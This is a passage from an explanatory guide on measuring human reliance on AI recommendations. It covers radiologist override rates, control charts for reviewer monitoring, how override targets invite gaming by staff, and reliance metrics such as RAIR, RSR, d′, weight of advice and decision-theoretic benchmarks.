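Women rejected 11.6 percent of positive findings and men 18.0 percent. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but one such result among several comparisons could easily be due to chance. Years of experience, number of scans read and time of day had no clear relationship with the rejection rate.

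How often radiologists looked at the AI's evidence was more revealing. The software recorded whether they hovered over an alert, which brought up the key image. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this:

| Share of alerts hovered over | Agreement with positive findings |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The groups of radiologists that hovered least and most had the same agreement rate. The researchers suggest that those who rarely hovered were relying on their own reading instead of the AI, while those who hovered often were examining the AI's evidence and finding reasons to reject it. If so, the same agreement rate can result from two opposite ways of working, which would call for different responses from a manager. But hovering is a crude measure of attention, and without reference answers nobody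 knows which group was more accurate.

### What happened at follow-up scans

Later scans seem to offer a way to tell whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI reading, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot in 54 percent of the follow-up scans, only the radiologist found one in 31 percent, and both found one in 15 percent. When the radiologist had first rejected the AI's positive finding, both found no clot in 65 percent of follow-ups and both found one in 31 percent. The radiologist did not reject a positive finding again in any of these follow-ups.

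The 54 percent is an unreliable measure of the radiologists' error rate, because a clot that was present in the first scan may be gone by the second. Even when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again in only 36 percent of follow-ups. The groups were also tiny. The published percentages are consistent with 48 patients whose radiologist had overridden a negative AI finding and 26 whose radiologist had rejected a positive one. These patients are unlikely to be typical, since doctors order second scans for patients they are worried about. The follow-up data are better for choosing cases for an expert to reread than for scoring the radiologists.

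### Control limits for a reviewer's monthly rate

A reviewer's override rate varies from month to month even when neither the reviewer nor the AI has changed. Control limits, which come from quality control in manufacturing, show how much variation to expect. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to use them for medical AI, to define a normal range and what counts as a breach. In language testing, *Monitoring the Performance of Human and Automated Scores for Spoken Responses* (Wang, Zechner and Sun, 2018) used the Shewhart chart, the classic control chart, to monitor human raters and automated scores.

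For a reviewer who checks *n* items in a month and whose usual override rate is *r̄*, the standard limits are

*r̄* ± 3√(*r̄*(1 − *r̄*)/*n*)

For a reviewer who usually overrides 10 percent of recommendations and handles 200 items a month, the limits are 3.6 and 16.4 percent. With 50 items a month, the upper limit is 22.7 percent and the lower limit falls below zero, so the reviewer could stop overriding without crossing it. When workloads are small, each point on the chart needs to combine several months of data. Narrowing the limits to two standard deviations is a poor fix because a team of 20 reviewers would then have about one false alarm a month.

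These limits assume that every month brings a similar mix of items. In the confidence example above, suppose the team usually overrides 5 percent of the high-confidence recommendations and 30 percent of the low-confidence ones, which makes 10 percent overall. A reviewer who happens to receive 100 of each should override about 35 of the 200, or 17.5 percent, and the simple chart would raise an alarm over entirely ordinary behavior. The remedy is to add up the expected override rate of each item, *rᵢ*, and set the limits around that total:

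Σ*rᵢ* ± 3√(Σ*rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*))

For this reviewer, the limits are about 20 and 50 overrides, and 35 is in the middle.

Monthly limits are slow to detect gradual drift. Luis and colleagues tracked the AI's outputs with a cumulative sum chart, which keeps a running total of small deviations, and the same method works for reviewers. Suppose a reviewer usually overrides 10 percent of recommendations, and the chart is designed to detect when the odds of an override halve, which lowers the rate to about 5.3 percent. Each accepted recommendation then adds 0.05 to the total and each override subtracts 0.64, but the total never drops below zero. While the reviewer behaves as usual, the total keeps falling back toward zero. If overrides become rarer, it climbs until it crosses a threshold. To set their thresholds, Luis and colleagues simulated 5,000 runs with no real change and chose the level at which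 about 5 percent of runs gave a false alarm.

On either chart, the usual rate should come from a fixed period in which reference answers showed that reviewers were doing well. If the analyst recalculates it every month from the whole team, the chart will not show a drift that the whole team shares. The radiologists' fall from 30 percent to 12 percent might not have triggered an alarm, because the comparison rate would have fallen too.

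### Why a target override rate invites gaming

Managers use control limits to decide when to look more closely, but the limits become targets once reviewers know that their own rates have to stay inside them. American prison systems, for example, commonly expect staff to override 5 to 15 percent of the custody levels that a scoring form assigns, about half of them upward and half downward. A reviewer who overrode a random 10 percent of forms, in random directions, would meet that standard.

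The easiest way for reviewers to meet a minimum override rate is to change borderline grades that nobody will dispute, whether or not the changes improve them. A maximum rate does harm even when reviewers are honest. If reviewers in the 1,000-answer example may override no more than 5 percent of recommendations, at least 50 of the AI's 100 wrong recommendations will go uncorrected.

NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how many days a patient would need in a nursing home. Case managers then decided whether to press for more days or recommend that payment stop, and a physician made the final decision. According to internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, case managers had a target of keeping total stays within 3 percent of the predicted days in 2022 and within 1 percent in 2023. Former employees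 said they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. UnitedHealth said it did not use the tool to deny care or give employees incentives to do so, and that the target was one of several measures and did not apply to individual patients.

The company calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients. If the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay a total of 101. A case manager who thought one patient needed five more days would have had to cut four days from the other nine patients' stays, however sick they were. Close agreement under such a rule doesn't show that the predictions were accurate, because the staff had a reason to make the stays match them.

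## Scoring reviewers against known answers

Reviewers A, B and C each override 100 of the AI's 1,000 recommendations, so an analyst needs reference answers to distinguish them. With those answers, the analyst can mark the reviewer's initial judgment, the AI's recommendation and the final decision on each item as right or wrong. Researchers have built many measures from these three facts, and the measures sometimes give conflicting results. Reviewer C relies on the AI too much by one common definition and too little by another, so a team should know which definition it is using before it asks C to change anything.

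### The eight possible outcomes of a review

Three things can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table lists the names for each combination, which Raees and Papangelis collected from three schools of research, and the number of times it occurs for reviewer C.

| Initial judgment | Recommendation | Final decision | Reviewer C | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
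|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 780 | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 80 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 40 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
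| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 30 | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance |

C and the AI agreed at first on 810 answers, of which 780 were right, and C changed none of them. Of the 120 answers that only the AI had right, C switched to the AI's answer on 80. Of the 70 that only C had right, C kept the original answer on 60. C's final score is 780 + 80 + 60 = 920.

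The traditional view compares the AI's recommendation with the reviewer's final decision and ignores the reviewer's initial judgment. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review took this view. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. It covers only the items where the reviewer and the AI initially disagreed, because initial agreement, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, does not show whether the reviewer relied on the AI.

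C and the AI were both wrong on 30 answers, so 30 students have the wrong grade whether or not C relied on the AI. The measures from the appropriateness view leave out agreements, so a reviewer can get a perfect score on all of them and still let all 30 errors through.

The dominance view, which only two of the 22 studies used, keeps all eight rows and measures how the AI changed the reviewer's decisions. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) subtract changes for the worse from changes for the better and divide by all changes, which gives a number between −1 and 1. C changed 90 decisions, 80 for the better and 10 for the worse, and so scores 0.78. The labels are easy to misread because "over-reliance" here means any switch to the AI's answer, including the 80 that corrected a mistake.

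The table works well for pass/fail decisions, where two wrong answers must be the same. On a ten-point scale, a marker might first give 4, see the AI's 6 and change to 6 when the reference answer is 8. The table would record all three answers as wrong and wouldn't show that the marker switched. If the marker moves only part of the way, to 5, researchers use a different measure, the weight of advice.

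### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

The comparison of A, B and C has already used the two rates from the traditional view. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts, which for C is 40/100 (40 percent). The under-reliance rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects, which for C is 40/900 (4.4 percent). An exam board is likely to want to know how often the reviewer would stop an AI mistake, which it can work out from the over-reliance rate.

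These scores do not show the board why a mistake got through. Of the 40 answers on which C accepted a wrong recommendation, C had already misjudged 30 before seeing the AI's output. On the other 10, C abandoned a right judgment for the AI's wrong one. The AI's influence therefore raised C's error rate on these 100 answers from 30 to 40 percent. Hiding the AI's output would not have prevented the 30 earlier mistakes, though a more knowledgeable marker might have.

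Two studies can also use the same name for different calculations. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divide by the number of initial disagreements, and their over-reliance formula counts only right judgments that the reviewer changed to wrong ones. C's over-reliance is then 10/190, or 5 percent, and C's under-reliance is 40/190, or 21 percent. C looks mainly under-reliant with these denominators and mainly over-reliant with the other pair, although the reviews are the same. A published rate means little without its numerator and denominator. Having both rates also helps, but researchers often report only one. Of the 22 studies, 13 reported over-reliance and 8 reported under-reliance.

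A good AI makes few mistakes, which makes the over-reliance rate hard to estimate. In a random audit of 200 answers, an AI that is right 90 percent of the time would be wrong on about 20. If reviewer C accepted 8 of those, the estimate would be 40 percent, plus or minus roughly 21 points. The under-reliance rate from the same audit would be based on 180 answers. The shortage of natural errors is one reason organizations plant their own.

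### RAIR and RSR

The appropriateness view replaces these rates with two others, both limited to disagreements. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces Schemmer's definitions. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) starts from the items where the reviewer was at first wrong and the AI was right, and is the share of them on which the reviewer switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) starts from the items where the reviewer was at first right and the AI was wrong, and is the share of them on which the reviewer held firm. For C:

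RAIR = 80/(80 + 40) = 67%

RSR = 60/(60 + 10) = 86%

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists two simpler measures that often accompany them. The switch fraction is the share of all initial disagreements on which the reviewer moved to the AI's answer, which for C is 90/190, or 47 percent. Accuracy with initial disagreement is the share of those disagreements on which the final decision was right, which for C is 140/190, or 74 percent. The switch fraction alone does not measure quality, since it would still be 47 percent if all 90 of C's switches had been mistakes.

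C takes advice better than most people in experiments do. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, who diagnosed skin lesions, looked for deepfakes, predicted rearrests and did several other tasks. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. When the AI was right and a person's own judgment was wrong, people adopted its answer in only 34 percent of cases. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their own answer in 80 percent of cases. These two figures are in effect RAIR and RSR, respectively.

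Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, found a similar reluctance among more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic studies, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy videos. After the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer 28 percent of the time, ranging from 13 percent for knee scans to 44 percent for spinal X-rays. The odds that they would drop a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one were about a fifth of the odds that they would keep it. The odds that they would keep a wrong diagnosis were 1.75 or 2 times the odds that they would switch to the AI's right one, depending on which of the paper's two pooled estimates is used. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that disuse is a bigger barrier than misuse in this kind of work.

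That may well be true of second opinions, since their participants all recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. It may not be true when reviewers see the AI's output from the start. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI somewhat more often in that case.

Cabitza and colleagues also propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It is the share of all cases in which the person followed right advice or resisted wrong advice, but a case in which the person and the AI agreed on the right answer counts only if the AI's answer made the person more confident. The score averaged 28 percent across the six studies. They call a score below 30 percent "poor" and one below 20 percent "insufficient." Suppose C settled all 190 disagreements correctly and agreement never changed C's confidence. C's grades would be 97 percent accurate, but the score would be 19 percent,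 or "insufficient." The score is therefore a poor basis for comparing reviewers who agree with the AI at different rates.

Campagner and colleagues point out that RAIR and RSR estimates are imprecise because each measure uses only a fraction of the cases. C's RSR is based on only 70 of 1,000 answers. In a batch of 100, it would be based on about seven, and a single decision would move it by 14 points.

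Reporting only RAIR or only RSR can mislead readers. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared ways of explaining an AI's output. People who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw explanations based on input features, by between 0.3 and 32.9 percent. But their RSR was lower than that of people who saw no explanation, by between 1.0 and 24.6 percent. The intervals are wide, but the pattern is familiar. The examples seem to have made people more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not switching was a good idea.

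Adding a reviewer's RAIR and RSR gives a quick check for this. The total is 100 percent for anyone who switches without regard to who is right. A reviewer who always switches has a RAIR of 100 percent and an RSR of zero, one who never switches has the reverse, and one who tosses a coin has 50 percent for each. C's total is 152 percent. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had a total of 114 percent, so they were only slightly better than chance at choosing when to switch.

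### Separating discrimination from willingness to override

A reviewer might catch many errors because they are good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones, or simply because they override a lot of recommendations. Signal detection theory measures these two tendencies separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) applies it to people who check an AI's work for mistakes.

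In signal detection terms, a wrong recommendation is the signal and an override is the response. Overriding a wrong recommendation is a hit, and overriding a right one is a false alarm. Reviewer C overrode 60 of 100 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 0.60, and 40 of 900 right ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.044. The hit rate is one minus the over-reliance rate, and the false-alarm rate is the under-reliance rate, so the method needs no extra data.

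The theory assumes that every recommendation causes the reviewer some doubt. The amount varies from item to item, following one bell curve for correct recommendations and another for wrong ones. The curves have the same width and usually overlap, but wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average. The reviewer overrides a recommendation whenever the doubt exceeds a fixed level. The sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the centers of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion is the fixed level, measured from the midpoint between the centers.

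*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96. For C, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.044) is −1.70, so *d′* is about 1.95 and the criterion is about 0.72. A positive criterion means the reviewer needs a lot of doubt before overriding.

Reviewer B, who overrides at random, has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 each. B's *d′* is therefore 0, which means B does not distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones.

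Reviewer A catches every error and never overrides a right recommendation, and the formula breaks down, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues adopt, is to add half an item to each count and one item to each total:

hit rate = (hits + 0.5)/(wrong recommendations + 1)

false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5)/(right recommendations + 1)

A's rates become 0.995 and 0.0006, and *d′* becomes 5.84. The correction hardly changes C's figure, so an analyst can apply it to every reviewer. But it has a large effect on short tests. A flawless reviewer who sees 5 wrong and 20 right recommendations gets a *d′* of 3.36 instead of 5.84, only because the test is shorter. Comparisons are fair only between reviewers who faced similar numbers of items. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating sensitivity from several tasks together.

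The score has to include false alarms. Otherwise, a reviewer who overrides every recommendation would get a perfect score, because they would catch every error. Peh and colleagues address this by including true but surprising statements alongside the false ones, so that indiscriminate suspicion lowers the score.

#### Where the criterion should be

A reviewer with a given *d′* can still choose how readily to override, and the best choice depends on how rare the AI's errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula. In a simplified form, which counts the benefit of a right decision as part of the cost of missing it, the reviewer should override only when the evidence favors "wrong" by a factor of at least

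β = (right recommendations/wrong recommendations) × (cost of overriding a right one/cost of accepting a wrong one)

The corresponding criterion is ln(β)/*d′*. In pass/fail grading, both mistakes give one student the wrong result, so they may be equally serious. If so, β is 900/100 = 9, and C's best criterion is 1.12, well above the actual 0.72. At 1.12, C would override about 44 wrong recommendations and 16 right ones. C would miss more AI errors, but accuracy would rise from 92 to 92.8 percent.

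C's actual criterion would be the best one if accepting a wrong recommendation were about 2.2 times as bad as overriding a right one. A medical school might weigh the errors this way if an AI could wrongly pass students on drug dosages. The calculation assumes that reviewers' doubts follow two equally wide bell curves, which may not be true in practice, so it is better for judging the direction of a change than its exact size.

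#### What counts as the signal

Published values of *d′* and the criterion are comparable only if the studies chose the same signal. Berger and colleagues look only at disagreements, counting a switch to right advice as a hit and a switch to wrong advice as a false alarm. By this convention, C's hit rate is 80/120, C's false-alarm rate is 10/70, *d′* is 1.50 and the criterion is 0.32. The criterion is again positive, but it now means a reluctance to take the AI's advice, whereas the 0.72 meant a reluctance to reject it. Both descriptions are correct, because C accepts most recommendations, usually agreeing with them, but rejects the AI's advice in slightly more than half of the disagreements.

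Berger and colleagues used the distinction between sensitivity and criterion to work out what had gone wrong in particular datasets. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing, while the AI was right 87 percent of the time. Taking more of its advice would have helped them a great deal, even if they remained poor at judging when it was right. In a dataset on the sentiment of book reviews, people were right 88 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. Their criterion was already close to neutral, so only greater sensitivity would have improved their accuracy much.

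In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The signal was the presence of the theme, which did not depend on the AI. Some participants worked alone, others saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and one group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Their criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone, depending on what came with the recommendation. The group that had the AI's help but no recommendation showed no clear shift.

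A similar shift in an exam could turn some wrong fails into wrong passes without changing total accuracy. Neither accuracy nor *d′* would reveal it. Benk and Miller also report that people who knew more about such puzzles were just as prone to the shift, but they were members of the public with some relevant knowledge, not working experts. Each person judged only ten items in the test phase, so the individual estimates must have been rough.

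### Measuring reliance against the best achievable result

Signal detection describes a reviewer's skill and caution, but it does not measure how many correct grades a team loses through weaknesses in each. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure these losses by comparing the reviewer with a hypothetical rational reviewer who sees the same item, recommendation and initial judgment and then chooses between the two verdicts.

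They begin with the reliance level, the probability that the reviewer ends up with the AI's answer when the two at first disagreed. In pass/fail grading it equals the switch fraction, so C's is 90/190, or 47 percent. Four scores then place C on a scale:

| Score | How to obtain it | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follow the AI or always follow the initial judgment, whichever is more accurate | 90% |
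| Actual performance | C's final decisions | 92% |
| Best score at C's reliance level | Follow the AI on 90 disagreements, chosen as well as possible | 94% |
| Rational benchmark | Settle each disagreement as well as possible | 97% |

The 97 percent is idealized because it assumes that the rational reviewer settles all 190 disagreements correctly and misses only the 30 answers on which both were wrong. That reviewer would follow the AI on 120 of the 190, or 63 percent, which Guo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance level. Reviewers above this level over-rely on the AI, and those below it, such as C at 47 percent, under-rely.

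C followed the AI only 90 times. Even if C had chosen those 90 perfectly, there would still be 30 answers on which the AI was right and C was wrong, so the best possible score at C's reliance level is 94 percent. The three-point gap between 97 and 94 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too seldom. The two-point gap between 94 and C's actual score of 92 is the discrimination loss. C followed the AI on 10 answers where it was wrong and didn't follow it on 40 where it was right. If C had followed it on 10 of those 40 instead of on the 10 where it was wrong, C would have gained 20 correct answers, or two points, at the same reliance level.

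Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the distance between the baseline and the benchmark, because that is the most that combining the reviewer and the AI could add. Here the distance is seven points. C's reliance loss is 3/7, or 43 percent, of the possible gain, and C's discrimination loss is 2/7, or 29 percent. C achieved the remaining 29 percent.

A reviewer's distance from the ideal reliance level can overstate the harm done, so measuring the loss in right answers, or in whatever payoff the organization cares about, has an advantage. If the AI and the reviewer are about equally likely to be right on some group of answers, it hardly matters whom the reviewer follows, even when their reliance is far from the ideal level.

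Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' measure covers the adoption of right recommendations but leaves out the rejection of wrong ones. This is a fair criticism of the reliance level on its own. A reviewer could follow the AI on 120 disagreements, the ideal number, but include all 70 on which it was wrong. The reliance level would then be perfect, but the final accuracy would be 83 percent. The discrimination loss would reveal this problem, so the objection is a reason to report both numbers rather than abandon the method.

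#### A more realistic benchmark

A realistic benchmark would be lower than 97 percent, because a real reviewer can't tell with certainty who is right from the answer, the AI's verdict and the initial judgment. Guo and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever every item is unique, because an analyst who looks up the best choice for each answer after the fact is giving the "rational" reviewer the reference answers. They treat that result as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar items, find the better choice for each group as a whole, and check on separate data that the groups are not too fine.

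We can group the 190 disagreements in the 1,000-answer example by the AI's confidence. Suppose 130 are on high-confidence recommendations, and the AI is right on 105 of them. The other 60 are on low-confidence recommendations, where the AI is right on only 15 and the initial judgment is right on 45. A rational reviewer who knew only this would follow the AI on the 130 and the initial judgment on the 60. The reviewer would then get 105 + 45 = 150 disagreements right, for a total accuracy of 93 percent.

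C loses one point against this benchmark instead of five. The true benchmark lies between 93 and 97, since a marker who reads the answers has more information than a confidence figure provides. In this example, C under-relies wherever the benchmark falls in that range, because the ideal reliance level with the confidence groups is 130/190, or 68 percent, which is even further above C's 47 percent.

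#### What the method found in earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalyzed three published experiments, using the upper bound for their main results and checking them against the grouped version. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues had given people law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. Explaining the AI's answers had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but getting them to follow it less often would have improved their results very little, because nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

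*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a compatible result from a newer experiment. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But their effect on how often people followed the AI was not measurably different whether the AI was right or wrong, so there is no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

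In the reanalysis of the hotel-review experiment, the benchmark was barely higher than the score for always following the AI. Even a fully rational reviewer could not have added much, because the people knew little that the AI did not. Guo and colleagues consider that experiment poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. An organization can compare the benchmark with the AI's own accuracy before it pays for human review. If the benchmark is barely higher, better reviewing habits will not improve results much.

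The remaining experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction right away. Asking people to predict first may bring them closer to the right amount of reliance without making them better at choosing when to rely on the AI.

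### Why the definitions conflict, and which one to use

C accepts 40 percent of the AI's wrong recommendations and rejects 4.4 percent of its right ones, so C's problem is over-reliance by the traditional definition. It is under-reliance by Guo and colleagues' definition, because C follows the AI in 47 percent of disagreements when the ideal is at least 63 percent.

The 40 percent and the 4.4 percent each represent 40 answers. The over-reliance rate is much larger because the AI makes nine times as many right recommendations as wrong ones. The over-reliance rate also includes the 30 answers that C and the AI both got wrong, which Guo and colleagues exclude because there was no disagreement to settle. They describe the same contradiction in published research. Teams of people and AI often do better than the people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the people should have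 followed the AI more. Yet when researchers apply the traditional definition to those teams, they find that the main failure is accepting the AI's mistakes.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, attributes the disagreement to how people grade a decision. An outcome-graded definition is based on whether the recommendation turned out to be right, while a strategy-graded definition is based on whether following it was sensible, given how reliable the AI and the person could be expected to be. If the AI is right on 95 percent of its high-confidence recommendations and a marker accepts one that happens to be wrong after a careful reading, the decision counts as over-reliance under the outcome-graded definition but as reasonable under the strategy-graded one.

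The outcome-graded rates are the right measure for questions about the grades themselves, such as how many AI errors get past the reviewers or whether a department's review meets a required standard. For these questions, a wrong grade matters even if the marker's strategy was sound, because the student still receives it. The outcome-graded rates are also the only option when the log has no initial judgments.

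The comparison with a rational reviewer is better for working out what a reviewer should do differently, provided that the team has initial judgments and uses a realistic benchmark. RAIR and RSR are a reasonable substitute when building a benchmark is too much work, since together they show how often a reviewer defers to the AI and whether they do so at the right times. *d′* is the most direct measure for comparing reviewers with different habits or checking whether training has improved their judgment.

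Using the wrong one can do damage. A manager who sees C's 40 percent over-reliance rate might tell C to be more suspicious. If C then overrides more readily without getting better at spotting errors, the signal detection model predicts that C will catch about 68 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 60, but will also override about 63 correct recommendations instead of 40. The accuracy of the final grades would fall from 92 to 90.5 percent.

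## Measuring how much weight reviewers give to AI scores

Reviewer C can only keep a verdict or switch to the AI's. A marker who scores essays out of 100, or a doctor who states a probability, can also move part of the way toward the AI's answer. Measuring reliance in these cases means working out how far reviewers move toward the AI's score and how far they should have moved.

### Weight of advice

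The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − initial score) / (AI's score − initial score)

If a marker first gives an essay 60, sees the AI's score of 80 and settles on 65, they have moved 5 of the 20 marks toward the AI's score, so the weight is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the marker ignores the AI and 1 if they copy it. Pass/fail grading allows only these two values, so the average weight over all disagreements equals the switch fraction, which is 0.47 for C.

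The ratio behaves badly when the two scores are close, and it does not exist when they are equal. If the marker gives 79, the AI gives 80 and the final score is 82, the weight is 3. Suppose the same marker moved 5 of 20 marks on nine other essays. The average over all ten is 0.53, although the weight was 0.25 on every essay but one. A pooled version avoids the problem by giving more influence to essays with a large gap:

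pooled weight = Σ(final − initial)(AI − initial) / Σ(AI − initial)²

For these ten essays, it is 0.25.

Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A marker who goes from 60 down to 57 after seeing the AI's 80 has a weight of −0.15, and one who goes up to 85 has a weight of 1.25. The AI's comments may have drawn the marker's attention to a mistake, or the marker may have changed their mind on a second reading. Setting these values to 0 or 1 makes the average tidier but hides the essays on which the marker did something other than average the two scores.

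The average weight can also differ from every individual marker's weight. If five markers ignore the AI and five copy it, the average is 0.5, although no marker moved halfway toward the AI's score. A manager who saw only the average would think the markers were combining their own scores with the AI's. Plotting each marker's weights would show the two groups.

### The best weight

A weight of 0.25 is too low only if the AI's score deserved more. Suppose the marker's errors have a standard deviation of σₕ and the AI's a standard deviation of σₐ, and that neither is too generous or too severe on average. The correlation between their errors is ρ. If the marker puts weight *w* on the AI's score and 1 − *w* on their own, the variance of the final error is

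(1 − *w*)²σₕ² + *w*²σₐ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσₕσₐ

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

best *w* = (σₕ² − ρσₕσₐ) / (σₕ² + σₐ² − 2ρσₕσₐ)

If the marker's errors have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the AI's errors have a standard deviation of 5, and the two are independent, the best weight to give the AI's score is 100/125 = 0.8. The marker in the example should therefore have moved from 60 to 76.

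Errors are often correlated, perhaps because fluent prose impresses the marker and the AI alike. With a correlation of 0.4, the best weight rises to 80/85 = 0.94, because the marker's score now adds less to what the AI's score already provides. The table lists the standard deviation of the final error, in marks:

| Weight on the AI's score | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
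| 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.25 | 7.60 | 8.08 |
| 0.8 | 4.47 | 5.14 |
| 0.94 | 4.74 | 4.97 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Automation neglect means giving the AI's score less weight than this benchmark, not just a weight below 1. If the errors are independent, a marker who uses a weight of 0.8 gives the AI's score the best possible weight, while one who uses 0.25 loses most of the possible improvement. If the marker were more accurate than the AI, with a standard deviation of 5 against the AI's 10, the best weight would be 0.2, and 0.25 would be slightly too much.

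A team with reference scores can find the best weight without estimating the two standard deviations and the correlation separately. It first subtracts any average bias from the marker's and the AI's scores, then puts the reference scores in place of the final scores in the pooled formula. Random errors in the reference scores make the estimate less precise but don't push it up or down, as long as they are unrelated to the marker's and the AI's errors.

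A marker who ignores the AI's score can still seem to move toward it. Suppose the marker rereads every essay and marks it again from scratch. Where the first score was too low by chance, both the AI's score and the marker's new one will usually be higher. If the errors are independent, 10 marks for the marker and 5 for the AI, the pooled weight would be about 0.8, which looks like ideal use of the AI. Real markers remember their first score, so the effect will be smaller. To measure it, a team can ask some markers for a second score without showing them the AI's, then calculate their pooled weight toward the hidden scores.

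### The radiology experiment

The most detailed estimate of automation neglect is in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The AI, CheXpert, estimates the probability of each of several findings from the X-ray alone.

The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results. For each finding, the radiologist set a slider to a probability and, unless they had ruled the finding out, said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

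The study had three groups of radiologists. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each of the four combinations of information. In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Weights can be estimated from the two smaller groups because the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI. For reference answers, the researchers averaged the probabilities given by five chest specialists and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50 percent.

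The main analysis covers two broad findings, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. For these findings, the AI was better than 78 percent of the radiologists at ranking positive cases above negative ones. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 18 percent.

Yet the AI did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Without any additional information, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from the reference answer (0 or 1). Adding the AI increased this distance by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. Adding the clinical history reduced it by 0.009, or 4 percent, so the radiologists were able to use extra information.

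The average was flat because gains and losses offset each other. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a probability near zero, and worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Someone who combined all the evidence correctly would not become less accurate, on average, from seeing more of it, so the radiologists must have made some mistake in combining the AI's probabilities with their own.

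### Estimating the weight on each source

To find the mistake, Agarwal and colleagues worked with log-odds. A probability of 80 percent corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of 4. Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence simply add up on that scale. The model is

log-odds with AI = *b* × (AI's evidence) + *d* × (log-odds without AI)

Here *b* is the weight on the AI's evidence and *d* is the weight on the radiologist's own judgment. Under Bayes' rule, the correct way to update a probability, both weights are 1. Unlike the weights in an average, they don't have to add up to 1. A *b* of 1 means using the AI's evidence in full rather than copying its answer. The researchers define automation neglect as *b* < *d* and automation bias as *b* > *d*.

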